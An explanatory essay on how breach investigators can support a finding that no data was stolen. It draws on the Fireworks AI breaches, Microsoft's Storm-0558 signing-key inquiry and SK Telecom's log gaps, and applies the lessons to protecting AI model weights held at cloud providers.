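# Proving a negative in breach forensics when logs and telemetry fall short

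## What a finding of no theft claims

Breach forensics is the reconstruction of what an intruder did inside a computer system, mostly from records the system made at the time. Many of its findings are positive, such as that an account logged in at a certain hour or that a file was sent to a certain address. A negative finding is a conclusion that something did not happen, and the most important one after a breach is usually that the intruder took no data. Negative findings are harder to support because one reliable trace can prove a theft, while a lack of traces is evidence against theft only to the extent that a theft would have left some.

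For frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, the main concern is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a trained model with the right software. Labs often store and run their weights on hardware that a cloud company (the provider) rents to many customers (its tenants). If the provider reports an intrusion, the lab must say whether the intruder took its weights, and much of the evidence is in systems the lab does not own.

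Something close to this happened in October 2026 to Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that an intruder broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) dates that attack to 23 October. The next day the intruder moved from the provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload there, which affected more customer data. Fireworks had already discovered another breach on 6 October, involving misused internal credentials. Claims Journal reports that this earlier breach "impacted", for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The Russian business outlet Инк explicitly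 lists model weights among the compromised data. Neither account makes clear whose models these were or whether the intruder copied them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Whether the Fireworks case changes that depends on what "impacted" means.

Fireworks was a tenant of the breached provider and a provider to others, so its own customers faced the same question. One of them, the workplace software company Notion, first received a wrong answer. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Fireworks told its partners on 2 November of unauthorised access that it believed had affected only synthetic test data, warned on 6 November that real customer records might be involved, and had a final list of compromised data by 8 November.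 The list included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, as Arghire reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

### Four meanings of "no evidence of theft"

Companies tend to announce negative findings with the phrase "no evidence". In November 2025 an intruder stole a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had found "no evidence of any effect on systems or data outside Mixpanel's environment". The investigation may have been excellent, but the same words would be true after a poor one. The security company Rapid7 (2015) complained that "no evidence" can describe anything from a careful study of extensive records to an organisation that collects nothing an investigator could use.

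At least four situations fit the phrase, and it helps to name them:

- No search: nobody has looked, or nobody has looked yet.
- No records: investigators looked, but the records that would have shown a theft had expired or never existed.
- Clean search: investigators went through complete records for the relevant systems and dates and found no sign of theft.
- No route: from the position that the intruder held, theft was technically impossible.

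A finding of no theft has no value as evidence if nobody searched for signs of theft or if there were no records to search. A lab can still carry out a missing search, but it cannot recover an expired log. Microsoft acknowledged in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) that its log retention policies had left it without logs showing the theft of a signing key, a secret that makes login tokens pass as genuine.

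In other cases nobody made the record. IBM notes that many operating systems do not log file activity by default, perhaps mainly because logging slows the machine, and that storing the extra logs costs money. Without these logs, a company may not know what an intruder took and may have to assume it was everything accessible. For personal data, the law firm Troutman (2022) describes the choice as all or nothing. The company can treat everyone's information as affected and notify them all, or treat no one's as affected and notify no one, and it runs legal risks either way.

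A search that finds no sign of theft is evidence that none occurred. Its strength depends on whether the records covered every route by which data could have left, for the whole period, and on how likely a theft was to show up in them. Bayes' rule can use that likelihood to revise the probability of theft. Few investigations have complete records for every route. Most rely on a mix of complete and partial records, and investigators should then disclose the gaps.

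A no-route finding rests on evidence about barriers rather than on missing traces. For example, the intruder may have controlled a billing system that had no network path to the weights and no key to decrypt them. The finding holds only if those barriers worked throughout the intrusion. An intruder with administrator privileges could have disabled a barrier and restored it afterwards, so a no-route claim also needs records of settings. Rapid7 would like companies to state that they have evidence of no compromise and to mention the detailed logs behind the statement. A clean search or a no-route finding can justify that statement.

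Investigators have an easier task when someone displays the supposedly stolen data. In June 2026, public posts claimed that a large set of Notion data was for sale. *Security update (July ‘26)* (Pyykonen, 2026) reports that Notion and an outside partner investigated and found the material to be fabricated. That finding refutes the seller's claim, though a fake sample would not by itself show that nobody else had taken anything. When someone steals model weights and keeps quiet about it, investigators have no sample to check.

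### Reach, access, copying, removal and use

"Taken" is as loose a word as "evidence". Several steps lie between a break-in at a provider and a stranger running the lab's model, and a negative finding can deny any one of them:

- Reach: the intruder gets to a position from which they could open the weights, with no further barrier in the way.
- Access: the intruder opens or reads them.
- Copying: the intruder makes another copy, which may still be on the provider's machines.
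- Removal: the copy leaves the systems that held the weights. Investigators call this exfiltration.
- Use: someone runs the model, modifies it or sells it.

An intruder must be able to reach files to access them, must access them to copy them, and must copy them to remove them. If the intruder could never reach the files, none of the later steps happened. Proof that no copy left the network, however, still leaves open whether the intruder read the files. Use fits this sequence less neatly, because an intruder may run a model on the provider's own machines without removing anything.

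The claim that a compromise "never reached" the weights is the strongest on the list because it rules out the earliest step, and with it all the others. "The intruder did not take the weights" rules out only removal. A lab with good network records but poor records of file access might be able to support only this weaker claim, in which case it should not publish the claim that the compromise never reached the weights.

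The steps also differ in how hard they are for the thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server that runs a model and has access to the unencrypted weights. This attacker must still send them out over the server's network, and the paper assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, while a list of passwords might take up a few kilobytes. A weight thief therefore has the most to hide during removal, which gives a lab some hope of a negative finding about removal even where its evidence about access is thin.

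Breach law also distinguishes access from acquisition. Dark Reading explains that some statutes apply only when personal data is acquired, while New York extended its own to cover unauthorised access as well. Network logs can help a lawyer show that data never left the client's systems, but that doesn't rule out unauthorised access, which is enough to trigger a statute like New York's.

### Where the weights sit and who holds the records

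A provider's data centres hold the model's weights in several places at once. A storage service keeps the master files, normally encrypted, and a separate service holds the decryption keys. To run the model, a machine with AI accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) fetches the files, obtains the key and loads the decrypted weights into memory.

Running a model for users, known as inference, multiplies these copies. *CloakLM* (2026) describes inference as spread across rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant regions, where the same model files stay in use through millions of requests. Training tends to take place on more uniform clusters under tighter control. Someone trying to steal a widely deployed model needs only one of its many copies and has a long time to find it.

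The provider's control plane sits above all of this and manages accounts, permissions, storage and machines. Someone who controls it may not need to break into the lab's machines, because they could grant themselves permission to read the stored files or attach a copy of a disk to a machine of their own.

What investigators have to work with is telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity. Much of it consists of logs, which are dated lists of events such as logins, file reads and changes of permission. It also includes alerts and counts of traffic. Traffic counts matter most for egress, the term for data leaving a network or a protected zone. The split of these records between the lab and its provider varies with the service and the contract, but a common pattern is this:

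| Place | Records the lab can usually obtain | Records that usually stay with the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Reads of its files through the normal service, if it has turned that logging on | Reads beneath the service, including those by provider staff |
| Keys | Requests to decrypt, with account and time | Administration of the key service itself |
| Machines running the model | Logs of the operating system and the model software | Activity in the layer beneath the rented machine; repairs and disk replacements |
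| Control plane | Changes that the lab's own accounts made | Actions by provider staff and internal systems |
| Network | Traffic counts for its own virtual network | Traffic on the physical network and out of the data centre |

An intruder who came in through the provider probably worked where the right-hand column applies. The lab can then search every record it has and find nothing, because any evidence would be in the half of the records it doesn't have.

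In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US State Department noticed the intrusion because it had bought a premium service that included a log of mailbox access, which customers without that service could not see. Only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

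Records are also limited by time. Log retention is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it, and dwell time is the interval between an intruder's entry and discovery. If dwell time exceeds retention, the company has already deleted the logs from the start of the intrusion by the time the search begins. Those logs cover the period when the intruder found a way in and may have taken whatever was most valuable. In the mailbox case, Microsoft published 15 May as the start of the compromise, about a month before the State Department discovered it on 15 June. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the compromise may have started earlier, because Microsoft had worked from logs with a standard retention of 30 days. An apparent first day at the edge of the logs is weak evidence of when an intrusion began.

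### Why a checksum does not help

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means that nobody has improperly altered the data, from confidentiality, which means that nobody unauthorised has read it. A lab can test integrity directly, without logs, by using a cryptographic checksum, a short number (often 256 bits) that software computes from the entire contents of a file. For a sound checksum, nobody knows a practical way to alter the file without changing the number. The lab records the checksum when it finishes the model and stores it where an intruder cannot change it. After a breach, even a year later, the lab computes the checksum again. If the two match, the stored weights are the same as the originals, although an intruder could have altered and then restored them in between.

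A checksum can show whether a file has changed, but no such test can show whether its confidentiality was preserved. Copying a file only reads it, so the checksum is the same before and after a theft. Some systems record when a file was last opened, but they store that record outside the file's contents, the next legitimate read may overwrite it, and an administrator can change it. A finding of no theft therefore covers the file's whole history, not just its present state. It claims that no one made an unauthorised copy from any place that held the weights, by any possible route, at any moment of the intrusion. A gap in the records for any place, route or moment leaves that claim unproven.

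Cursor, another Fireworks customer, makes coding software. It had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data from the storage area, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The storage area was read-only, a restriction that protects data from being altered but did not prevent the theft.

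### Why nobody can revoke stolen weights

Some of the data that the attacker copied from Cursor contained further credentials, which gave access to other Cursor tools. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to plant a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. Network Security Magazine reports that Cursor deactivated the key it had given to Fireworks and revoked and replaced others, steps that any company can take when it loses credentials.

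Replacing a password or key works because it is useful only while some service accepts it, and the owner can tell the service to stop. Replacement does not undo what the thief did in the meantime. But a company in doubt can replace every credential the intruder might have seen, after which it matters much less whether the intruder saw them. It is therefore practical to assume the credentials were stolen, and the company can often do without a finding that they were not.

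Stolen weights run on any suitable hardware without any service's approval, and the lab cannot turn off a copy in someone else's possession. *CloakLM* points out that a competitor could use a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, so a thief could strip them out and redistribute an unrestricted version, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards safe deployment.

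Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but they still lack safeguards, and a model that was dangerous in the wrong hands when it was new may remain so after its maker retires it. After a breach at its provider, a lab can change its keys and rebuild its machines to protect the weights it stores there next, but this doesn't recover a copy someone has already taken. Whether the weights were stolen therefore still matters, even if the lab assumes they were and responds accordingly.

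## The Storm-0558 signing key: what Microsoft could and could not establish

After the mailbox intrusion of 2023, Microsoft had to work out whose mail Storm-0558 had read and how the group had obtained the signing key it used to get in. Within weeks, Microsoft had a list of victims that it considered nearly complete. In March 2024, when the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, finished its review, Microsoft still could not explain how the key was lost. The same company ran both inquiries under the same pressure, so the difference in results is mostly due to the records it had for each.

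### How one old key could open any mailbox

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies them, and signs it with a private key. The mail server checks the signature against the matching public key and accepts the token if the signature is valid. Someone who steals the private key can therefore create tokens in anyone's name that services accept as real, without needing a password. Microsoft (2023) calls this token forgery.

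The key that Storm-0558 held dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed this because it had trouble hardening its consumer key systems. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a large cloud outage linked to that manual process. It had no automatic alert for aging active keys, so services still accepted signatures made with the key seven years after its creation.

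The stolen key was meant for consumer accounts and should not have opened a government mailbox. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the details of its consumer and enterprise keys in one shared list, for applications that served both kinds of customer. The software libraries it supplied to developers checked whether a signature was valid, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft explained that its mail developers moved to the shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the libraries made both checks. After that, whoever held the stolen key could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. This route into enterprise mail presumably did not exist before 2022, which is one of the few firm limits on the dates in the case.

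Storm-0558 targeted only a small share of the accounts it could have reached. Besides the 22 organisations, the intrusion affected 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

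### How the State Department noticed

The premium log the State Department had bought, MailItemsAccessed, tracks access to mailboxes. State's analysts had built their own alerts on it, drawing on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. One alert, called Big Yellow Taxi, fired several times on 16 June 2023, a day after the analysts first saw odd activity in the mail system. Normal activity could have triggered it, and it had raised false alarms before, but the analysts followed it up and contacted Microsoft the same day. The Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail, so buying it would not have been enough on its own. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later re-enacted the mailbox access and concluded that the intruder could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

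Microsoft took another ten days to understand what the State Department had found. It assumed at first that the group was stealing properly issued tokens, probably with malware on victims' devices. Working from Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) needlessly spent two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could.

The assumption failed when Microsoft's analysts compared the intruder's credentials with the company's logs of issued tokens and found no match. They then suspected a stolen enterprise key. On 26 June they discovered that the signatures came from the 2016 consumer key, so Microsoft, which had been investigating thefts from its customers, now had to investigate a theft from itself.

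Microsoft says it stopped its web mail from accepting tokens signed with the key on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked the last consumer uses on 3 July. The Board writes that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but it also dates the discovery that the tokens were forged to two days later, so Microsoft's sequence is easier to believe.

### Forty-six hypotheses

On 27 June Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating. Staff from its incident response, threat intelligence and security teams listed the ways in which the key might have got out and arrived at 46 hypotheses. Some were remote. One was an insider who stole the key while Microsoft was creating it, and another was an adversary with a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. Microsoft assigned teams to each hypothesis and, as the Cyber Safety Review Board reports, gave them three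 things to prove:

- how the theft had occurred;
- that it could no longer occur in the same way;
- that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today.

Only proving how the theft occurred depends on old records. Engineers can attempt the other tasks on current systems, for example by trying to move a dummy key out by the suspected route and checking whether anything stops it or raises an alarm. A company can therefore close and monitor every route on its list without learning which one the thief used. Microsoft could claim some such progress by July 2023, when it wrote that its improvements to the key systems would disrupt the methods it believed the group could have used.

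This protection covers only the routes on the list. If Storm-0558 took the key by a 47th route that nobody thought of, all 46 teams could close and monitor their routes while the real one stayed open. The Board made a related point when it called the loss of a key through unknown means far more significant than the loss alone, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

Microsoft found no evidence of an intrusion into its identity system, a breach of the signing system's perimeter or a malicious insider. The strength of these findings depends on the records behind them, and the Board's report does not list the records used to test each hypothesis. It does state that Microsoft lacked the logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the group stole the key. Some of the findings may therefore come from searches of adequate records, while others may show little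 more than that the records were gone.

The most promising lead was an earlier intrusion. Between April and August 2021, Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network through the account of an engineer who had come from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured a login token and reused it. The group went through documents on Microsoft's cloud management and identity systems.

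So Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's network and had been looking for the right kind of thing. But Microsoft gave the Board no specific evidence connecting the two intrusions. It thought they were probably linked because it knew of no other time Storm-0558 had entered its network. That is a fairly weak reason, because Microsoft could only count the intrusions it had noticed. It had missed the compromised laptop when it connected the engineer to its network, and it learned of the 2023 intrusion from a customer.

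After re-examining the 2021 intrusion, Microsoft also began scanning its network for stray copies of the 2016 key. A stray copy would have been evidence of a leak even if no logs survived. The scan was still under way when the Board reported, nine months after the Storm-0558 intrusion was discovered.

### The crash-dump account and its correction

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had concluded its technical investigation and published an explanation. Microsoft wrote that the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory that engineers use to diagnose the crash. Crash dumps should leave out secrets, but this one contained the key because of a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which a computer finishes its tasks. Staff later moved the dump from the isolated production network to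 a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the engineer's compromised account could access it.

Microsoft added that it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft, but that this was "the most probable mechanism". The Stack (2023) quotes Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, who called the post "top notch" and thought it had reset the bar for transparency. The Stack also noted that the account was a best guess. Even so, the wording gave readers good reason to trust most of it. Microsoft admitted to missing evidence only for the last step, when the intruder copied the dump. It presented the earlier steps, including the presence of the key in the dump, as findings of its investigation.

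It had not found them. Soon after publication, according to the Board, Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It had only theorised that such a leak was technically feasible. On 12 March 2024 it placed a correction above the original text, which changed the account as follows:

| Point | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The key in a crash dump | A dump from April 2021 contained it | Microsoft has not found a dump that contains it |
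| The race condition | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment |
| Moving the dump | Consistent with standard debugging processes | Not prohibited at the time, so it could have happened; prohibited now |
| Scanning for stray keys | Scanners missed the key; Microsoft had fixed this | The inquiry has revealed limits in the scanning technology, which Microsoft will address as it finds them |
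| State of the inquiry | Concluded | Ongoing |

Microsoft withdrew the claim that the key was in the crash dump. It kept a broader version as its "leading hypothesis", in which operational errors let key material leave the signing environment and the group then reached it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineering account. Microsoft did not rule out a crash dump, but under this version the key could have left in some other file. The Board records that Microsoft had privately come to consider the crash dump no more probable than other theories of how the group got the key. The published correction does not make this clear.

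Failing to find the dump does not disprove the theory. A file from 2021 may have been routinely deleted, and Microsoft admitted that its scanners were imperfect. But the same reasoning applies to the other hypotheses that involve a stray copy, so it gives no reason to prefer a crash dump. The leading hypothesis seems to rest on opportunity, in that the group had an engineer's account and the rules at the time would have allowed a leak.

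The original text, which remains below the correction, still lists as its first improvement the fix for a race condition that had let the key into crash dumps, although Microsoft says in the correction that the race condition did not have this effect. As of May 2026, Microsoft's July 2023 analysis of the intrusion still had a note saying that the company had completed its investigation into the key, with no mention of the correction.

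Microsoft took six months to publish the correction. It acknowledged the error to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 and said it was still debating when to update the post. When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information" and that it would consider an update once the investigation was complete. The privilege claim covered only the company's deliberations about a correction, since Microsoft had already told the Board that it had found no dump. On 5 March 2024, after several more questions, Microsoft promised an update in the near future, and it published one a week later.

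Microsoft had told the Board early on that it considered the errors "not material", and the correction changed neither the number of victims nor the advice to customers. The Board disagreed. Customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the cause would judge the risk of staying with its cloud differently from those who knew it had not found it.

### Why Microsoft could count the victims but not trace the theft

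Microsoft's systems had stopped signing new tokens with the 2016 key, but its services still accepted the key's signature. Every new token with that signature therefore came from the intruder. Investigators could search for the signature and treat every match as hostile, whereas they usually have to separate hostile logins from thousands of normal ones by judging whether a time or location looks odd.

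The intruder's tokens for enterprise mailboxes also stood out because they were signed with a consumer key, and Microsoft noted that none of its own systems signs tokens this way. A consumer signature was normal for personal accounts, so the search there depended entirely on the key being out of use. Storm-0558 kept trying the key after Microsoft had invalidated it, which gave investigators more of its activity to trace. Microsoft also obtained the malware that the group used to sign its tokens.

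None of this would have worked if the group could have used the key in private. A signing key is useful only when someone presents its signature to a service that accepts it, and here Microsoft ran that service and kept a record. Stolen model weights can be used without any such service, so a lab should not expect to be able to count later uses as Microsoft could.

The key may have been copied only once, at any moment between 2016 and the spring of 2023, and copying it required only reading a file or a piece of memory. If the leading hypothesis is right, this happened in 2021, and Microsoft had deleted the relevant logs long before anyone knew to look for them. Even surviving logs might not have settled the matter, because an engineer's account opening files in a debugging environment looks like normal work. Nothing in the record would have marked the access as hostile in the way the old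 signature marked the tokens.

The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to signing keys and the systems that hold them, and keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggested keeping some of the most valuable logs for ten years or more. If Microsoft had followed such a rule for the 2016 key, in 2023 it would have had access records going back to the key's creation.

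Even the count of victims changed. In July 2023 Microsoft put the number of affected organisations at about 25; the Board later put it at 22. Microsoft first reported three affected accounts to the NCSC, then found more British victims. The State Department knew of twelve of its own compromised mailboxes by 24 June and identified a thirteenth only from a seized server that the group had rented. By November 2023 the numbers had settled, and Microsoft believed it had identified exactly which individuals the group had targeted. Investigators can make such a count when an intrusion leaves a clean marker, but they still have to find every log in which the marker might appear.

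### Other services and other keys

In July 2023 Microsoft stated that "No other environment was impacted" beyond the email it had described. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government*, Shir Tamari, head of research at the cloud security company Wiz, argued that the stolen key might also have worked on SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams and customers' own applications that accept Microsoft logins. The Board agreed that the group could have reached other applications if it had chosen to.

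Wiz described what the key could be used to access, while Microsoft described what Storm-0558 had accessed. Microsoft based its confidence on extensive log analysis and on tracking the group directly, and it thought the group had held back to lower the risk of discovery. This is a reasonable case for Microsoft's own services, because a search for the old signature should work wherever the logs record which key signed a token. The case is weaker for applications that other companies run, because they check tokens on their own servers and the evidence of a forged login may be in logs that Microsoft does not hold.

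The Board was less satisfied about whether the group had accessed other keys and sensitive data, a possibility it said "remains unresolved". The search that identified the victims detects only tokens signed with the 2016 key, so it could not show whether other keys had been stolen. If the group had also stolen a key in daily use, its forged tokens would have been signed with the same key as a vast number of genuine ones. To find them, Microsoft would have had to check each token against a record of every token it had issued. Google built such a system after Chinese hackers attacked it in 2009, and gives many of its credentials a unique identifier that it records when it issues them. The Board recommended the practice to other providers.

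After Microsoft blocked the stolen key, it saw no more activity involving signing keys, and Storm-0558 returned almost immediately to phishing for passwords. Microsoft took this as an indication that the group could not use or access any signing keys. If the group had held a second working key, it would probably have used it. But within days Microsoft had also revoked every consumer key that was valid at the time of the incident and replaced enterprise keys, so any other keys the group had stolen would have stopped working too. These observations are evidence of what the group could still do in the summer of 2023, but they have little bearing on what it had copied in earlier years.

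Replacing the keys could also do nothing about other sensitive data that might have left along with the 2016 key.

### What the customers could check for themselves

Most victims learned of the intrusion from Microsoft and could not check what it told them. Microsoft turned on premium logging for victims who lacked it, but the new logs covered only activity from that day onward. It could not supply MailItemsAccessed records for earlier weeks because it had never collected them for customers without the premium licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft could not, and in some cases did not, show victims all the data they needed.

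The Commerce Department was one of them. Microsoft informed it on 23 June and at first reported that the group had accessed and taken its data on 21 June. Later audit logs from Microsoft showed that the first access was on 6 June. For a time, Commerce was working from a start date 15 days too late, and any assurance that its mail had been safe in the first half of June would have been wrong.

Commerce also learned that some of Microsoft's information came from additional logs available only to Microsoft's internal teams. It asked for these logs so that it could make its own assessment, including of its subordinate bureaus, but received only parts of its audit logs and a list of network addresses to search for. The Board concluded that this incomplete set had impaired the department's assessment. Microsoft had never created some of the records, and Commerce saw only part of those that did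 exist.

Britain's NCSC also had limited ability to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because none of the UK victims had the enhanced logs. The Board could report only that the group had taken an unknown number of emails from the British accounts, whereas the State Department had been able to say how many it lost.

The start of the intrusion is uncertain because the published date, 15 May, is about as far back as Microsoft's 30-day logs go. The Board notes that the first malicious activity in those logs came some days after the group had set up its servers, as one would expect if the logs began a few days after the intrusion did.

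Some independent evidence supports 15 May. Microsoft tracked the group's servers across the internet by their technical characteristics, which does not depend on mailbox logs, and the earliest server dedicated to using forged tokens appeared on that date. But the same analysis describes this as a shift to dedicated servers, and it lists eight other network addresses that the group used during the campaign before 15 May, the first of them on 9 March. Although this does not prove that anyone was reading mail in March or April, it makes it harder to treat 15 May as the first day of the intrusion rather than the first day that Microsoft could see.

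After the intrusion, Microsoft gave all its users some of the logging it had previously reserved for premium customers. The Board wanted a common standard under which customers would receive, at no extra charge, logs of all access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, kept for at least six months. Six months of logs would have let the victims look back to mid-December 2022. That would probably have settled when the group first entered their mailboxes, but it would not have covered the 2021 intrusion, which happened more than a year earlier.

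### Microsoft's statements in 2025 and 2026

When Microsoft corrected its post in March 2024, it promised further updates if they were relevant to customers or the industry. As of June 2026, it had added none to the post. Microsoft reported in *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on its security programme, that it had moved the signing keys for consumer and enterprise logins into more secure, hardware-based storage and now replaced them automatically. It said it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which use hardware to shield their memory from the rest of the cloud.

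The April 2025 progress report, published almost two years after the discovery, describes these measures as protection against the methods "that we suspect the actor used". The summary page of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), from the same programme, mentions neither Storm-0558 nor the stolen key. If Microsoft has since learned how the key was stolen, it has not announced it in any of these sources.

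## Stating the claim and mapping which records cover it

Microsoft learned in the course of its two inquiries which questions its logs could answer. An investigator can find out much of this in the first few days, before searching any log, by drawing up a coverage table. The table sets the routes by which the data could have left against the dates for which a usable record of each route survives. Drawing one up takes five steps:

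1. State the claim, naming the data and every place that held a copy.
2. Set the earliest date on which the intruder could have been inside.
3. List the routes to each copy.
4. For each route, name the record that a theft would leave and who holds it.
5. Mark the dates for which that record survives.

A mistake in an early step carries through to the rest. If the investigator misses a copy, the table has no rows for the routes to it but may still look complete. Investigators in South Korea missed copies in 2025, and when they found them, they had logs for only a small part of the intrusion.

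### SK Telecom's 143 days of logs

On 18 April 2025 an intruder copied 9.82 gigabytes of SIM card data from three servers at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government: SKT Negligent in USIM Leak Incident*. The data included about 27 million subscriber numbers, covering practically every customer. Many people feared that criminals would clone their phones. Cloning also requires the IMEI, a number that identifies the handset, and on 29 April a joint team of government and private investigators announced that no IMEIs had leaked.

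An official explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of SKT Customer Device ID Leak Raises Concerns Over Cloned Phones* (2025) that the team had based its announcement on an urgent check of 38 servers known to store IMEIs, where it found no malware. It then inspected more than 30,000 servers and found others that stored IMEIs temporarily while the company authenticated customers. Malware had infected two of these, which held 291,831 IMEIs in unencrypted files. The team was right about the 38 servers, but its announcement covered all the IMEIs before it had found every place they were stored.

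On 8 May, before the team corrected itself, a member of parliament asked whether the authorities could be 100% certain that no IMEIs had leaked. The team's deputy head, Lee Donggeun, replied that the team had confirmed this "up to the first investigation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms Additional SKT Servers Infected with Malware*. His answer described the evidence fairly, and the April announcement would have been sounder if it had stated the same limit.

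On 19 May the team disclosed the infected servers and the limits of its records. The Korea Times' *27 mil. user records leaked in SK Telecom data breach* (2025) reports that firewall logs from 3 December 2024 to 24 April 2025 showed no leak. The first malware dated from 15 June 2022, and the team could not tell whether anything had leaked between then and 2 December 2024. Kan (2025), in *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in South Korean telecom data breach*, gives the same end date from the ministry's briefing and says the team could not tell because no firewall logs existed for the earlier period. The Asia Business Daily's first report ended the gap in December 2023, but its fuller one, *Malware Found on SKT Servers Containing Personal Data and IMEI* (2025), ends it on 2 December "of last year", meaning 2024.

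The team's final report, in July 2025, moved the first known intrusion back to 6 August 2021. The share of the period that the logs cover therefore depends on the start date:

| Start of the period | Days to 24 April 2025 | Days with firewall logs | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2022, first malware known in May | 1,045 | 143 | 14% |
| 6 August 2021, first intrusion in the final report | 1,358 | 143 | 11% |

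These are shares of time. Turning them into a probability that nothing leaked takes further assumptions, including when a thief would have acted.

August 2021 is a more cautious start for the gap than June 2022, because the first server the intruder entered contained unencrypted passwords for other servers, and someone with a working password may not need malware to read a file. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) still describes the gap in the final report as two and a half years, which counts from June 2022. That date is defensible because it seems to be when malware reached the servers that held the IMEIs.

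The Asia Business Daily's *SKT: Cloned Phones Impossible with IMEI Leak* quotes SK Telecom and the ministry describing the same evidence differently. The company stated that the IMEIs "have not been confirmed as leaked", while a ministry official said it was "impossible to know" what had happened before the logs began. The company's statement was true, but for 902 of the 1,045 days it had no firewall log that could have confirmed a leak.

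Some reports of the May briefing also stated the finding too broadly. Kan writes that "no data was leaked" during the period the firewall logs cover, but the intruder took the SIM data on 18 April, six days before those logs end. The finding makes sense only for the IMEIs and the other personal data on the newly discovered servers. Specifying the data in the claim avoids this confusion.

SK Telecom also failed to use logs it had. After one of its servers restarted abnormally in February 2022, the company checked only one of the server's six logs. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the other five could have revealed malware on a core server that authenticates calls, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. A coverage table therefore needs to show whether anyone has searched a record as well as whether it survives. The company also handed over two servers in a condition that prevented forensic examination,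 according to the Chosun Ilbo's *SK Telecom ordered to waive cancellation fees after data breach*, so a server on an inventory may still yield no evidence.

### Finding every copy of the weights

A lab's claim should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. For example, a lab might claim that "between 1 January and 30 June, nobody copied the weights of model M without authorisation from any system run by provider P." This specifies the data, the period, the act and the place. It doesn't cover copying on the lab's own premises or at other providers, which need separate claims.

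The name "model M" may cover more than one file. Training software periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the last few may be nearly as good as the finished model. Engineers also make versions for particular tasks, and compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. A thief might well prefer a compressed version, since it is smaller and does much the same work. The lab should decide which of these count as model M, and record the decision, before it learns which ones the intruder could reach. Otherwise it will be tempted to exclude those.

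The lab can then list where each version is stored. Besides the master files, which are easy to list, it needs to include replicas in other regions, backups, the local disks of machines that load the model, copies engineers made for tests, and disks the provider has removed for repair. The local disks most resemble SK Telecom's temporary IMEI files, because software fills them automatically and people tend not to think of them as a place where the company keeps its weights.

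The lab can start by asking the engineers, but they will only report the copies they remember. It can find others by searching its storage. Software can compare the checksum of each large file with those of known weight files, which finds exact copies but misses compressed or repackaged ones. To catch those, the lab can look for all files large enough to hold a useful share of the model and have someone explain each one. For storage that only the provider can see, the lab has to ask the provider to run the same searches and describe how it did them.

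### Setting the earliest entry date

The oldest trace investigators find may not mark the start of an intrusion, as in the SK Telecom and Storm-0558 cases, so investigators should look for an event before which a theft was impossible.

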